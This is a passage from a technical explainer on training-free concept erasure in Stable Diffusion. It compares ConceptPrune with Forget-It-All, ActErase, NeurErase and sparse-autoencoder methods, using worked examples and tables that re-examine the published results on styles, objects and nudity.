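| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | no | no | keep |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes | delete |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.66 | no | no | keep |
| 4 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | yes | no | keep |
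| 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | yes | yes | delete |

Weights 2, 4 and 5 pass the ranking test. Weight 4 has the largest magnitude in the row, but its hidden neuron is more active without the concept, so it fails the comparison test and stays. The method removes weight 5, even though it has the smallest magnitude in the row, because its hidden neuron is very active on the target prompt. The row becomes (0.8, 0, 0.3, −0.9, 0).

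On the target prompt, the output was

$$0.8 - 2.0 + 0.6 - 0.9 + 1.2 = -0.3$$

and is now $0.8 + 0.6 - 0.9 = 0.5$. On the reference prompt, the output was

$$0.96 - 0.5 + 0.66 - 1.35 + 0.2 = -0.03$$

and is now $0.96 + 0.66 - 1.35 = 0.27$. Pruning has shifted the target output by 0.8 and the reference output by 0.3. The edit affects the target more, as intended, but the reference output has moved too, because hidden neurons 2 and 5 were also active there.

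When used for compression, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. If it used the target activations for calibration and deleted 60% of the row, it would remove weights 1, 3 and 4 and keep the two that ConceptPrune deletes.

The target output shifted by only 0.8, although the deleted weights had scores of 2.0 and 1.2, because their contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel. With $k$ at 20%, ConceptPrune would delete weight 2 alone, and the target output would go from −0.3 to 1.7, a shift of 2.0. So deleting more weights can change an output less. Such effects may average out over thousands of outputs, but they are one reason to check the pictures for each value of $k$ instead of assuming that a higher value always erases more.

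Because the comparison test has no margin, it can delete a weight whose neuron is almost equally active in both runs. This would happen in the example if hidden neuron 4 had a reference activation of 0.99 instead of 1.5. Weight 4 would then pass the test and be the third one deleted. The target output would shift by 1.7, from −0.3 to 1.4. The reference output would shift by about 1.2, from 0.43 to 1.62, which is four times the shift in the original example.

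### Single weights, not whole neurons

The same five hidden neurons also feed a second output, through the weights (0.9, 0.1, −0.7, 0.6, 0.05). Their activations haven't changed, so the target scores are 0.9, 0.4, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The ranking test selects weights 1, 3 and 4. All three come from neurons that are more active on the reference prompt, so they fail the comparison test and no weights in this row are deleted.

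Hidden neurons 2 and 5 therefore lose their links to the first output but keep their links to the second. They respond to the concept as before, and whatever they pass to the second output still reaches the rest of the network.

In the smallest of the 16 matrices, each row has 1,280 weights. With $k$ at 2%, about 26 weights per row pass the ranking test at each step. Each hidden neuron in that layer has 320 outgoing weights, so on average it can lose at most six or seven per step.

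However, some neurons may lose far more weights than others. A hidden neuron that is much more active than the rest will rank near the top in almost every row where its weight isn't tiny. If it is also more active on the target prompts, ConceptPrune will cut most of its weights and nearly silence it. Cutting single weights is therefore gentler than silencing whole neurons mainly when activity is spread fairly evenly across the layer.

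### Choosing the sparsity level

Chavhan and colleagues say they varied $k$ from 0.5% to 5% for each concept and chose the value that best balanced erasing the target with retaining unrelated concepts. They publish the results for Van Gogh in a plot that also includes $k$ = 7.5%.

They measured the trade-off between erasure and retention with CLIP similarity, testing erasure on prompts for Van Gogh's style and retention on a subset of the COCO captions. They judged that 2% and 2.5% both gave strong erasure with little loss of retention, and used 2% in the main experiments.

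| Concept | Sparsity level $k$ |
|---|---|
| Five painters' styles | 2% |
| Ten ImageNette objects | 2% |
| Nudity | 1% |
| Gender, in either direction | 5% |

The same value, 2%, worked for five painters and ten objects, so it is a reasonable starting point for erasing another style or object. The choices for nudity and gender are harder to assess without their plots. The value for gender is also the highest in the stated search range, so a higher one might have reversed gender more often, but with more damage elsewhere.

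Searching over $k$ alone also ignores the cut-off $\hat{t}$, even though raising either one enlarges the mask. A low $k$ with many steps might erase a concept as well as a high $k$ with few steps and do less harm. The Van Gogh plot varies only $k$, and the earlier search for $\hat{t}$ varied only the number of steps, so neither would reveal a better pair.

In principle, trying several values of $k$ needs only one set of calibration runs. The top 1% of a row always lies inside the top 2%, and the comparison test doesn't involve $k$, so each mask contains the masks for all lower values. However, the code released by Chavhan and colleagues takes $k$ as an argument ("skill_ratio") of the command that finds the weights, so anyone trying several values would have to store the activation norms separately to avoid repeating the runs.

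COCO captions are also a lenient test of retention, because everyday scenes probably share fewer weights with Van Gogh than other paintings do. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), which has the same lead author as *ConceptPrune*, suggests how much such a test can miss. It uses Wanda scores on the same feed-forward layers to find weights that reproduce particular training images.

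*Finding DoRI* (2025) examines the side effects of deleting such weights. Wanda pruning at 10% sparsity seemed to remove the memorised images, and pictures for harmless prompts still matched their text well. The paper also tested paraphrases of the memorised prompts, which asked for the same concepts, such as a woman, without triggering the memorised image. After pruning, the pictures for these paraphrases matched the text less well and were of lower quality. The deleted weights had evidently helped to generate those concepts as well as the memorised images.

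The size of that damage doesn't carry over to ConceptPrune, which used a fifth of that sparsity level for styles and erased a concept instead of a single image, but its measurement has the same flaw. If pruning mostly damages related concepts, a sweep that scores retention on unrelated captions will favour values of $k$ that are too high. For Van Gogh, a better sweep would have scored retention on other painters at every value of $k$.

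### How many weights go

The matrix sizes can be used to check Chavhan and colleagues' figure of about 0.12% of the model's weights. The U-Net in ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, a published copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser, has 859,520,964 parameters and transformer blocks of width 320, 640 and 1,280. The hidden layer in each feed-forward block is four times as wide as the block, so $W_2$ has $d$ rows and $4d$ columns for a block of width $d$.

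| Block width $d$ | Number of blocks | Weights in each $W_2$ ($4d^2$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 409,600 | 2,048,000 |
| 640 | 5 | 1,638,400 | 8,192,000 |
| 1,280 | 6 | 6,553,600 | 39,321,600 |
| All | 16 | | 49,561,600 |

These matrices hold 5.8% of the U-Net's parameters. Two per cent of their weights is 991,232, or 0.115% of the U-Net, which rounds to the published figure. But 2% is the most that ConceptPrune can delete based on a single denoising step. The comparison test lowers the number of weights deleted, and combining the masks from ten steps raises it.

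| Share of the 16 matrices deleted | Weights | Share of the U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495,616 | 0.058% |
| 2% | 991,232 | 0.115% |
| 3% | 1,486,848 | 0.173% |
| 20% (ten masks of 2% with no overlap) | 9,912,320 | 1.15% |

The true figure for a style or an object depends on how much the ten masks overlap. Chavhan and colleagues plot the mask's density, the percentage of weights it marks, in each layer for nine concepts, and report values between 1% and 3%. The plots more likely show the combined masks than the single-step masks their definition describes, because a single-step mask's density can't exceed $k$, which was at most 2% for all nine concepts.

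If so, the ten steps select mostly the same weights, and the total is between 0.06% and 0.17% of the U-Net. The claim of about 0.12% is then plausible as a typical value. A density of 3% would give 0.173%, so 0.12% isn't an upper limit, although the same analysis also says "less than 0.12%" of the model's parameters. Including the text encoder's 123 million parameters in the total only lowers the 0.173% to 0.15%. The average across layers can also mislead, because the six widest matrices hold 79% of the weights and largely determine the count.

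Gender may well be an exception. With $k$ at 5%, one step can mark up to 2.5 million weights (0.29% of the U-Net), and ConceptPrune combined the masks from 20 steps.

Even if the 0.12% figure is correct, it is a poor measure of how much the edit changes the model. Wanda could remove half the weights from LLaMA-7B's linear layers and leave it working because it chose the weights that contributed least. ConceptPrune removes some of the largest contributors in each row, so each deletion can have a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier work on language models, in which zeroing only the few unusually large activation coordinates badly damaged a model's ability to predict text.

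## Removing several concepts, and silencing units other than single weights

ConceptPrune finds a separate mask for each concept. To erase several concepts at once, Chavhan and colleagues take the union of the masks and delete every weight that at least one mask marks. Each mask comes from the intact model, so the order of the concepts doesn't matter, and adding another takes only one more calibration.

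The union grows as concepts are added, as it does when ConceptPrune combines masks across denoising steps, and it grows faster the less the masks overlap. If ten masks each mark 2% of a matrix and overlap only by chance, the deleted share is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$$

and for 50 concepts it is about 64%. Every preserved concept has to do without all of those weights.

Chavhan and colleagues compared ConceptPrune with UCE, the closed-form edit of cross-attention, on erasing several objects together. UCE erased slightly more, with 4% accuracy on the erased classes compared with 7% for ConceptPrune. Its pictures also matched their captions better, with a CLIP similarity of 31.0 compared with 29.9 for ConceptPrune. The unedited model scored 31.3. FID was about the same for both methods (17.5 for ConceptPrune and 17.7 for UCE).

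Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, reran both methods on all ten ImageNette classes. This time ConceptPrune erased more than UCE, with 7.3% accuracy against 8.6%, which reverses the earlier order. UCE again had the higher CLIP similarity (29.25 against 27.93), so in both comparisons ConceptPrune's union of masks did more harm to other pictures.

### How Forget-It-All chooses weights

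Forget-It-All is a training-free pruning method that Deng and colleagues designed to erase many concepts. Like ConceptPrune, it zeroes single weights in $W_2$, which both papers call neurons. It differs in how it scores the weights, selects them and combines the masks.

The score starts from Wanda's product of weight size and input activity and adds a third factor:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2\cdot\frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|_2\,\|Y_i\|_2}$$

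Here $X_j$ holds the activations of input $j$ at every position, and $Y_i$ holds the values of output $i$. The new factor is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The norm of $X_j$ cancels, which leaves $|W_{ij}\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle|/\|Y_i\|_2$. Deleting the weight removes the vector $W_{ij}X_j$ from the output, and the score is the length of that vector's projection onto the output. Without the absolute value, the scores in a row would add up exactly to the size of the output:

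$$\sum_j \frac{W_{ij}\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|_2} = \frac{\langle Y_i,Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|_2} = \|Y_i\|_2$$

An input at right angles to the output scores zero, however active it is. Removing such an input still changes the output, so treating it as noise, as Deng and colleagues do, is an assumption. The absolute value also hides whether a weight adds to the output or works against it.

The method computes this score on several pictures with the concept and several without it, and then takes

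$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean scores with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. Unlike ConceptPrune, this ranks weights by how much the concept raises their score, and it requires a margin. With ten pictures in each set, as in the experiments, a weight unrelated to the concept would pass by chance about two or three times in 100, rather than about half the time, if the noise were roughly normal and equally large in both sets.

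The margin may not matter much in practice, though. Deng and colleagues also tried a single picture per set, which leaves no spread to measure and therefore no margin. Accuracy on the erased classes was 2.7%, compared with 1.9% for ten pictures, and CLIP similarity hardly changed. The later ranking steps probably exclude most of the small differences.

Instead of combining masks from separate steps, Forget-It-All averages over the steps:

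$$A_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean of } S_{ij} \text{ over the steps}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of steps at which } S_{ij} \text{ is in the layer's top } r_1)$$

The second term favours weights that respond steadily over those that spike once. The two terms have equal coefficients but may not have equal influence, because the share lies between 0 and 1 while the mean depends on the scale of the activations. Deng and colleagues set $r_1$ to 5% for nearly every concept and find that the first ten steps are usually enough.

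The last stage ranks the weights by $A$ twice, once within each row of the matrix (channel-wise) and once across the whole matrix (layer-wise). It selects only the weights in the top $r_2$ of both rankings. In the smallest $W_2$, the top 1% is about 13 weights per row and 4,096 in the whole matrix. The row ranking limits how many weights any one output can lose. Unlike ConceptPrune's row ranking, the layer ranking protects outputs that have little to do with the concept.

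In Deng and colleagues' ablation on ten objects, accuracy on the erased classes was 1.9% with both rankings, 2.4% with the row ranking alone and 2.8% with the layer ranking alone. For nudity, using both left 32 detections, while the single rankings left 42 and 49. But using both also gave the lowest CLIP similarity in each test (for objects, 29.46 against 29.67 and 29.82). This is odd, because at the same $r_2$ the intersection deletes no more weights than either ranking alone, so it should erase less and do less damage. Perhaps the sparsity levels differed between the runs. Either way, the ablation shows more of a trade-off between erasure and quality than a clear gain.

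Another ablation supports ConceptPrune's choice to prune $W_2$. With all ten objects as targets, pruning $W_2$ left 1.9% accuracy, compared with 7.0% for $W_1$, 38.9% for the cross-attention keys, 73.4% for the cross-attention values, and about 80% for self-attention.

### Sparing the weights that many concepts share

Forget-It-All deletes the union of the $C$ concept masks, except for weights that appear in at least $\lceil \alpha C\rceil$ of them. Deng and colleagues call these exceptions concept-agnostic neurons, reasoning that a weight tied to the church, the tench and the chain saw probably helps to draw pictures in general. With ten objects and $\alpha=0.6$, the method keeps weights that appear in six or more masks.

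The ten masks together marked 207,571 weights, and Deng and colleagues tested several thresholds:

| Weights spared | Number spared | Accuracy on erased classes, % | CLIP similarity on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain union) | 0 | 1.6 | 28.32 |
| In 8 or more masks | 127 | 1.7 | 29.12 |
| In 6 or more masks | 1,348 | 1.9 | 29.46 |
| In 4 or more masks | 6,014 | 5.2 | 29.78 |

The unedited model's CLIP similarity is 31.42, and the plain union lowers it by 3.1 points. Sparing 127 of the marked weights, or 0.06%, recovers 0.8 points. If that result holds up, those weights caused about a quarter of the measured damage. This would fit the finding from language models that a few unusually large activations matter far more than the rest. A useful control would be to spare 127 marked weights chosen at random.

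About 80% of the marked weights appear in only one concept's mask, and the other 42,562 appear in two or more. The published counts imply that the union is between 68% and 78% of the combined size of the ten masks, so overlap only modestly slows the union's growth as concepts are added. ConceptPrune's masks may overlap more, because its tests let through more general-purpose weights.

Li and colleagues looked for the linear layers that respond most to each of 40 concepts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of layers two concepts share divided by the number either one uses. Buildings overlapped a good deal with one another, and some pairs from different categories reached 0.71, the value for two sets of six layers with five in common. More overlap is expected for whole layers because they are much coarser than single weights, but this means that a method that silences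 larger units is likely to affect more concepts.

The sparing rule depends on the concepts being different. If someone erases five breeds of dog, the weights common to all five masks may be the ones used to generate dogs in general, and sparing them could help preserve other breeds. If the list contains two words for the same thing, the rule spares the weights most clearly tied to it. Deng and colleagues' nudity prompts use "naked" and "sexual". With both words as separate concepts and $\alpha=0.6$, the threshold would be two, and every weight in both masks would survive. Deng and colleagues recommend using only one of the words, but then the threshold is $\lceil 0.6\rceil = 1$, and the published rule spares every marked weight and deletes nothing. The method presumably skips this step for a single concept.

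Painters' styles may be a milder case. Deng and colleagues needed $\alpha=0.8$ to erase five painters' styles well, compared with 0.6 for objects, possibly because the painters' masks share weights for painting in general. If too many of those weights are spared, the model can still produce the styles.

### How well it works

| Test | Unedited | ConceptPrune | UCE | Forget-It-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
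| Ten objects erased: accuracy, % | 90.3 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Same models: CLIP similarity on COCO | 31.42 | 27.93 | 29.25 | 29.56 |
| Five objects erased: accuracy, % | 86.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Five other objects: accuracy, % | 94.3 | 53.7 | 72.9 | 76.4 |
| Five painters erased: FID on COCO | 14.5 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Nudity: body parts detected | 743 | 148 | 182 | 32 |

These are all Deng and colleagues' own measurements. For the five-object test, the table averages their class-by-class figures, which differ from their printed averages by up to about a point. Forget-It-All differs most from ConceptPrune in how well it preserves the objects that were not erased. After ConceptPrune erased five classes, a classifier recognised only 22.5% of the gas pumps, compared with 67.9% after Forget-It-All and 94.7% for the unedited model.

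Forget-It-All still appears to lower accuracy on the preserved objects by about 18 points. Some of that drop may come from the test, because MACE also scored only 78% on the preserved objects, even though it left 58.5% of the pictures of erased objects recognisable. The unedited figures come from the ten-object experiment, and the five-object table has no unedited baseline.

The style results contain an inconsistency. On the painters' prompts, Deng and colleagues report a CLIP similarity of 42.1 for the unedited model and 31.9 for UCE, a drop of ten points. Yet UCE lowered the similarity on only 44% of the prompts. For both figures to be right, the similarity on those prompts would have to fall by more than 20 points on average, so the baseline of 42.1 is probably wrong. The comparison between edited models doesn't depend on that baseline. Forget-It-All scored only slightly lower than ConceptPrune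 (27.5 against 27.9), but it had the better FID.

Deng and colleagues also added 40 more ImageNet classes. As more concepts were erased, classifier accuracy on them fell further for Forget-It-All, ConceptPrune and UCE, and FID and CLIP similarity both got worse. The lower accuracy could be a sign of damage, since a classifier can't recognise a church in a ruined picture. Deng and colleagues put Forget-It-All's practical limit at about 45 objects and expect quality to decline further for hundreds.

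The method adapts to a larger model, SDXL, where accuracy on ten erased objects was 3.2%, compared with 12.6% for UCE. It is also quick, taking about 11 seconds per concept in one measurement and 1.4 minutes in another. But it needs some tuning. The published settings use an $r_2$ of 3% for the parachute, golf ball and gas pump and 0.7% for the other seven objects, and the only way to learn that a concept needs the higher value is to prune it and look at the result.

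### Switching off or replacing activations

Deleting a weight affects every denoising step. A method can avoid this by changing activations while the model runs instead of changing the weights. NeurErase, as Li and colleagues describe it, finds concept-related neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and switches them off during the early denoising steps, so the later steps run on the intact network. This should protect fine detail, but it may let a style return, because the middle steps can still change style after the composition has settled.

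Concepts seem difficult to erase from the value projections. Chavhan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both found that pruning these projections left many of the objects recognisable. But those tests removed a small percentage of single weights. If NeurErase's neurons are whole coordinates of the value vector, switching one off is a stronger intervention, equivalent to zeroing an entire row of $W_V$ for the steps when it is off.

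Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, work on the feed-forward layers but replace activations instead of zeroing them. They first run the model on prompts with and without the concept and compute importance scores $I_t$ (with) and $I_s$ (without). The mask marks the places where

$$I_s \geq \tau \quad\text{and}\quad I_s < I_t$$

for some threshold $\tau$. During generation, the method overwrites the marked activations with averages from the prompts without the concept.

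The threshold applies to the score without the concept, whereas ConceptPrune ranks by the score with it. Taken literally, this rule excludes a neuron that is inactive until the concept appears, which is arguably the best candidate for removal. The method instead targets activity that is already important for ordinary pictures and rises when the concept is present.

In the earlier five-neuron example, deleting weights 2 and 5 shifted the reference output as well as the target output. Suppose we instead set the activations of hidden neurons 2 and 5 to 1, their value on the reference prompt. The target output, originally −0.3, becomes

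$$0.8 - 0.5 + 0.6 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.2$$

and the reference output doesn't change at all, because 1 is what those neurons produced anyway. But the replacement also reaches the second output, which ConceptPrune left untouched, because an activation feeds every output in the layer.

Real prompts don't match the calibration prompts this closely. On an unrelated prompt, the usual activation may be far from the stored average, and overwriting it brings in content from other pictures. Sun, Zhong and colleagues report richer backgrounds in their edited pictures and count this as an improvement. Their FID is slightly better than the unedited model's (16.65 against 17.00), but CLIP similarity fell from 31.38 to 30.42, as one would expect if the added detail had little to do with the caption.

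Replacement doesn't always do less damage than zeroing. Li and colleagues tried both on the layers they had located, using the layers' outputs for an empty prompt as the replacement. On COCO prompts, zeroing the weights gave a CLIP similarity of 21.5 and replacement gave 17.5, while fine-tuning the same layers gave 24.6. Li and colleagues changed whole layers, and Sun, Zhong and colleagues warn that replacing entire feature maps degrades the image, so the mask is essential to ActErase.

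For several concepts, ActErase also takes the union of the masks. Where masks overlap, it averages the replacement activations of the concepts involved. It has no rule for leaving shared positions unchanged, so as concepts are added, stored averages replace more of each layer's activations.

On nudity, ActErase left 6 detected body parts out of 665, compared with 33 for ConceptPrune and 182 for UCE. It also resisted attacks better than ConceptPrune in the same paper. These comparisons need some caution, because when Deng and colleagues reran ConceptPrune, it left 148 detections out of 743 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 94 out of 718 on version 1.5, much worse than 33 out of 665. The ActErase paper's UCE row for version 1.5 also exactly matches Deng and colleagues' row for version 1.4, so at least one of the two papers probably copied older results. AdaVD, another method compared with ActErase,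 had an FID of 163, which suggests it wasn't working properly in that set-up.

### Features that stand for one concept

A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Silencing it then affects all of them, and no choice of neurons avoids the problem if the network stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which Tinaz and colleagues used to study the denoising steps, offer a way around this. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into feature values $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

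$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\,w_i$$

Each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, which can involve every coordinate of $h$. Removing a feature means subtracting $z_iw_i$ from $h$, which changes many neurons slightly instead of silencing a few completely. The subtraction has no effect when the feature is inactive.

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on text embeddings and erases a concept by manipulating one of the autoencoder's features. Because this "single neuron" belongs to the autoencoder, changing it can alter many coordinates of the text embedding at once. According to *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method chooses the feature by scoring each one on how often it is active multiplied by its average strength.

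In Shi and colleagues' comparison, this single feature reduced nudity detections from 646 to 17. Chavhan and colleagues' pruning of the text encoder reduced nudity by only 9%. The text evidently contains enough information to block most of these pictures, so the weaker result may be due to pruning individual weights rather than to intervening in the text encoder.

Suppressing one feature doesn't always remove a concept, though. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used public autoencoders trained on four transformer blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but for the church, suppressing any one of the five most active features left the building at least partly in place.

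The method therefore selects a group of features. It scores each feature by taking its share of the block's total activity on prompts with the concept and subtracting its share on prompts without it. It picks the block with the highest-scoring feature and keeps every feature in that block with at least 20% of the top score. It then multiplies the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and scales the others in proportion to their scores. This goes further than removing the features because it pushes the block's output away from the concept. The method then fine-tunes the block to produce the corrected outputs on its own, with a second loss term that keeps its outputs unchanged for other prompts.

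Xiahou and colleagues also use the autoencoders to test whether pruning is precise. They compare the 20 most active features before and after an edit. If $r_c$ is the share that stays the same on prompts with the concept and $r_{\neg c}$ the share on other prompts, the score is

$$\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

On this measure, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. ConceptPrune averaged 0.58 over four concepts, and Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90. ConceptPrune scored 0.43 for the parachute, so its edit disturbed the leading features more on prompts without a parachute than with one. This is direct evidence that the deleted weights served other concepts. But Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may favour methods built on the same kind of autoencoder.

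Their picture-based results also favour Concept Acupuncturist. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased the concept in 95% of pictures on average, compared with 51% for ConceptPrune, and the two methods had about the same FID. But ConceptPrune's average includes a rate of only 26% for the parachute, while Li and colleagues got 93.5% with the same method, model and concept. Differences in the prompts, the classifier or the pruning settings must explain much of that gap.

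When Xiahou and colleagues erased two concepts from the same model, sparse features reduced the interference between them only if the edits were in different blocks. Nudity and Van Gogh's style had their main features in different blocks, so the two edited blocks could be combined without further training. Both concepts stayed erased in over 92% of pictures, although FID rose by 16 and 9 points. The church and the parachute shared a block and had to be erased one after the other. The success rate for the church dropped from 80% to 64%, while the rate for the parachute stayed at about 40%.

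OrthoEraser addresses interference between features. The directions $w_i$ aren't orthogonal, so subtracting one also shifts others. Shi and colleagues rank features by how much more active they are on nudity prompts than on matched harmless ones, and temporarily remove the top few. They then run the encoder again to find which harmless features changed most. The method protects these coupled features.

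Let $d$ be the combined contribution of the nudity features, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled features' directions. The method subtracts only the part of $d$ at right angles to that span:

$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\,(I - QQ^\top)\,d$$

In a two-dimensional example with $h=(5,6)$, $d=(3,4)$, $\lambda=1$ and a protected direction of $(1,0)$, plain subtraction gives $(2,2)$, which cuts the protected coordinate from 5 to 2. OrthoEraser subtracts only $(0,4)$ and gives $(5,2)$. This preserves the protected coordinate but also leaves in place the part of the nudity vector that lay along it. The more a concept overlaps with the protected directions, the less of it this method can remove, and it would remove none of a concept that lies wholly inside the protected span.

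OrthoEraser still achieved strong results on nudity. It left 5 detections out of 646, and its CLIP similarity on COCO was 31.33, against 31.34 for the unedited model. Shi and colleagues also report an FID of 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the next best method, but they describe their FID as the distance from the original model's pictures. The other methods' values appear to be ordinary distances from real photographs, where even the unedited model scores about 14 to 17. If so, the two FIDs measure different things, and the gap between them is little evidence of an improvement.

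### Permanent edits, run-time edits and prior training

| Method | What it selects | What it does | Where the change is | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | single weights in $W_2$ | zeroes them | in the weights | none |
| NeurErase | value neurons in cross-attention | switches them off in early steps | at run time | none that Li and colleagues mention |
| ActErase | parts of feed-forward activations | replaces them with stored averages | at run time | none |
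| *A Single Neuron Works* | one feature of the text embedding | changes its value | at run time | an autoencoder |
| Concept Acupuncturist | features in one transformer block | reverses them, then fine-tunes the block | in the weights | autoencoders (public ones will do) and the block itself |
| OrthoEraser | features in one layer, apparently of the text encoder | subtracts their unprotected part | at run time | an autoencoder |

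Anyone who downloads a model can remove a run-time edit, just as they can switch off a safety filter. Run-time edits can also slow down image generation. Xiahou and colleagues measured 73% extra time on SDXL-Turbo for SAeUron, which runs autoencoders inside the denoiser. Edits to the text embedding should add much less time, because the text encoder runs only once per prompt.

Some run-time edits could be made permanent by changing the weights. If a method always replaced hidden neuron $j$ with the same constant $c_j$, one could get the same effect by adding $c_j$ times column $j$ of $W_2$ to the layer's bias and then zeroing that column. This doesn't work if the replacement varies between positions or steps. NeurErase acts on only some steps, so storing its edit would require shipping two versions of $W_V$ and swapping them partway through generation.

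The autoencoder methods aren't strictly training-free, because fitting an autoencoder takes gradient descent. But one autoencoder can serve many concepts, and choosing the features for a new concept takes only forward passes. Concept Acupuncturist also needs gradient steps for each concept. Its fine-tuning took about 11 minutes using stored inputs and outputs for the block, and would have taken 21 minutes if the training had run through the denoising process.

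Methods that learn their masks also fall outside the definition, because they use training to decide what to mask. Two examples are *Sculpting Memory* (2025), which Deng and colleagues describe as combining dynamic masks with optimisation, and *Minimalist Concept Erasure* (2025). The finished model can look just like one from ConceptPrune, with some weights or neurons set to zero. Training lets the choice depend on the joint effect of all the deletions, which ConceptPrune's score does not measure, but it requires the gradient computation that ConceptPrune avoids.

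## Checking that the concept is gone and what else was damaged

Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune mostly by erasing one concept at a time and generating images from ordinary prompts that weren't designed to defeat the edit. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests for nudity, objects and painters in *Roots Beneath the Cut*. They mainly wanted to know whether pruned concepts can be brought back. They had no erasure method to promote, so they had little reason to make ConceptPrune look weak.

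### Nudity and gender

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 796 pictures with nudity and the pruned model produced 47. This is a 94.1% reduction, compared with 88% for ESD and 85.6% for UCE in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues used the same model and prompts and counted 461 such pictures before pruning and 74 after, an 84% reduction.

The two teams must have set up their nudity detectors differently, since their counts for the unedited model were 796 and 461. This difference probably doesn't explain the weaker erasure, because Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged fewer pictures from the unedited model than the other team's did, but more from the pruned one. That suggests the two pruned models behaved differently.

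Other reruns also vary. The reduction calculated from Deng and colleagues' counts of body parts is 80% on version 1.4 and 87% on version 1.5, and from Sun, Zhong and colleagues' counts it is 95%. ConceptPrune clearly removes most of the nudity that I2P prompts produce, but the published 94.1% is near the top of the range.

Unlike the other tests, the gender test uses a prompt that still asks for a person, so deleting the weights tied to "male" should produce a woman rather than an empty scene. The 87% success rate is an average over 35 professions from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias, with a spread of 12 points either way. The gender of the person in each picture was classified with CLIP. Chavhan and colleagues present this as evidence that gender-specific weights exist, but don't recommend the edit as a remedy for bias. They report no measure of damage to other pictures, although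 this edit uses the highest sparsity level and the most denoising steps of any in the paper.

### Objects

To test object removal, Chavhan and colleagues pruned a separate model for each of the ten ImageNette classes. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 1.7% of the pictures meant to show it, and the other nine objects in 85.9% of theirs. The figures were 2.7% and 80.2% for UCE, and 12.5% and 66.9% for ESD.

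Zhang and colleagues used six of the same classes and six others from ImageNet, with the same settings and 500 pictures per class. They also measured the unedited model. The table gives classifier accuracy in per cent.

| Object erased | Erased object, unedited (Zhang and colleagues) | Erased object, pruned (Chavhan and colleagues) | Erased object, pruned (Zhang and colleagues) | Other objects, pruned (Chavhan and colleagues) | Other objects, pruned (Zhang and colleagues) |
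|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 86 | 6 | 8 | 82.8 | 78 |
| Golf ball | 81 | 0 | 16 | 87.8 | 88 |
| Gas pump | 83 | 0 | 7 | 83.0 | 81 |
| Parachute | 94 | 7 | 6 | 80.6 | 74 |
| Chain saw | 71 | 0 | 0 | 91.5 | 82 |
| French horn | 99 | 3 | 2 | 88.2 | 81 |
| Mountain bike | 97 | – | 1 | – | 75 |
| Starfish | 100 | – | 32 | – | 79 |
| Spider web | 96 | – | 22 | – | 83 |
| School bus | 99 | – | 2 | – | 76 |
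| Racket | 97 | – | 4 | – | 83 |
| Candle | 97 | – | 1 | – | 77 |

On the six shared classes, the rerun left 6.5% of the erased objects recognisable on average, compared with 2.7% in the original. Most of that gap comes from the golf ball. Four of the six new objects, all except the starfish and the spider web, disappeared about as completely as the old ones, so the method works on objects its developers never tried.

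One possible explanation is that the fixed settings, which came from trials on Van Gogh and a parachute, delete too few weights for some concepts. Deng and colleagues' own method similarly needed a higher sparsity level for three of the ten ImageNette objects. If the masks were too small, we would also expect little damage to other objects. This fits the results for the golf ball and the spider web, where pruning lowered accuracy on other objects by 5 and 10 points. But pruning for the starfish lowered it by 14 points, and a starfish still appeared in a third of the pictures meant to show one.

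### How much accuracy the other objects lost

Chavhan and colleagues report an average of 85.9% for preserved objects, but give no baseline for the unedited model. If Deng and colleagues' baseline of 90.3% applies here, pruning lowered the average for these objects by about four points.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss. On average, the classifier recognised the other objects in 93% of pictures before pruning and 80% after it. Accuracy fell for all 12 edits, including by 19 points for the parachute edit.

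The comparison with UCE is also weaker than it looks. Chavhan and colleagues ran their own method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but copied the figures for UCE, ESD and Forget-Me-Not (another fine-tuning method) from earlier papers. UCE's accuracy on preserved objects is between 77% and 81% for nine of the ten classes, roughly what we'd expect if the unedited model in the UCE experiments scored about 80% and UCE did almost no damage. ConceptPrune's lead of nearly six points would then come from the difference in set-up between the experiments. When Deng and colleagues ran both methods themselves and erased five objects together, UCE preserved the other objects much better than ConceptPrune did.

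Four classes appear both in the main results and in the ablation that compared layers, and their figures for preserved objects disagree:

| Object erased | Preserved accuracy, main results | Preserved accuracy, ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 80.6 | 72.8 |
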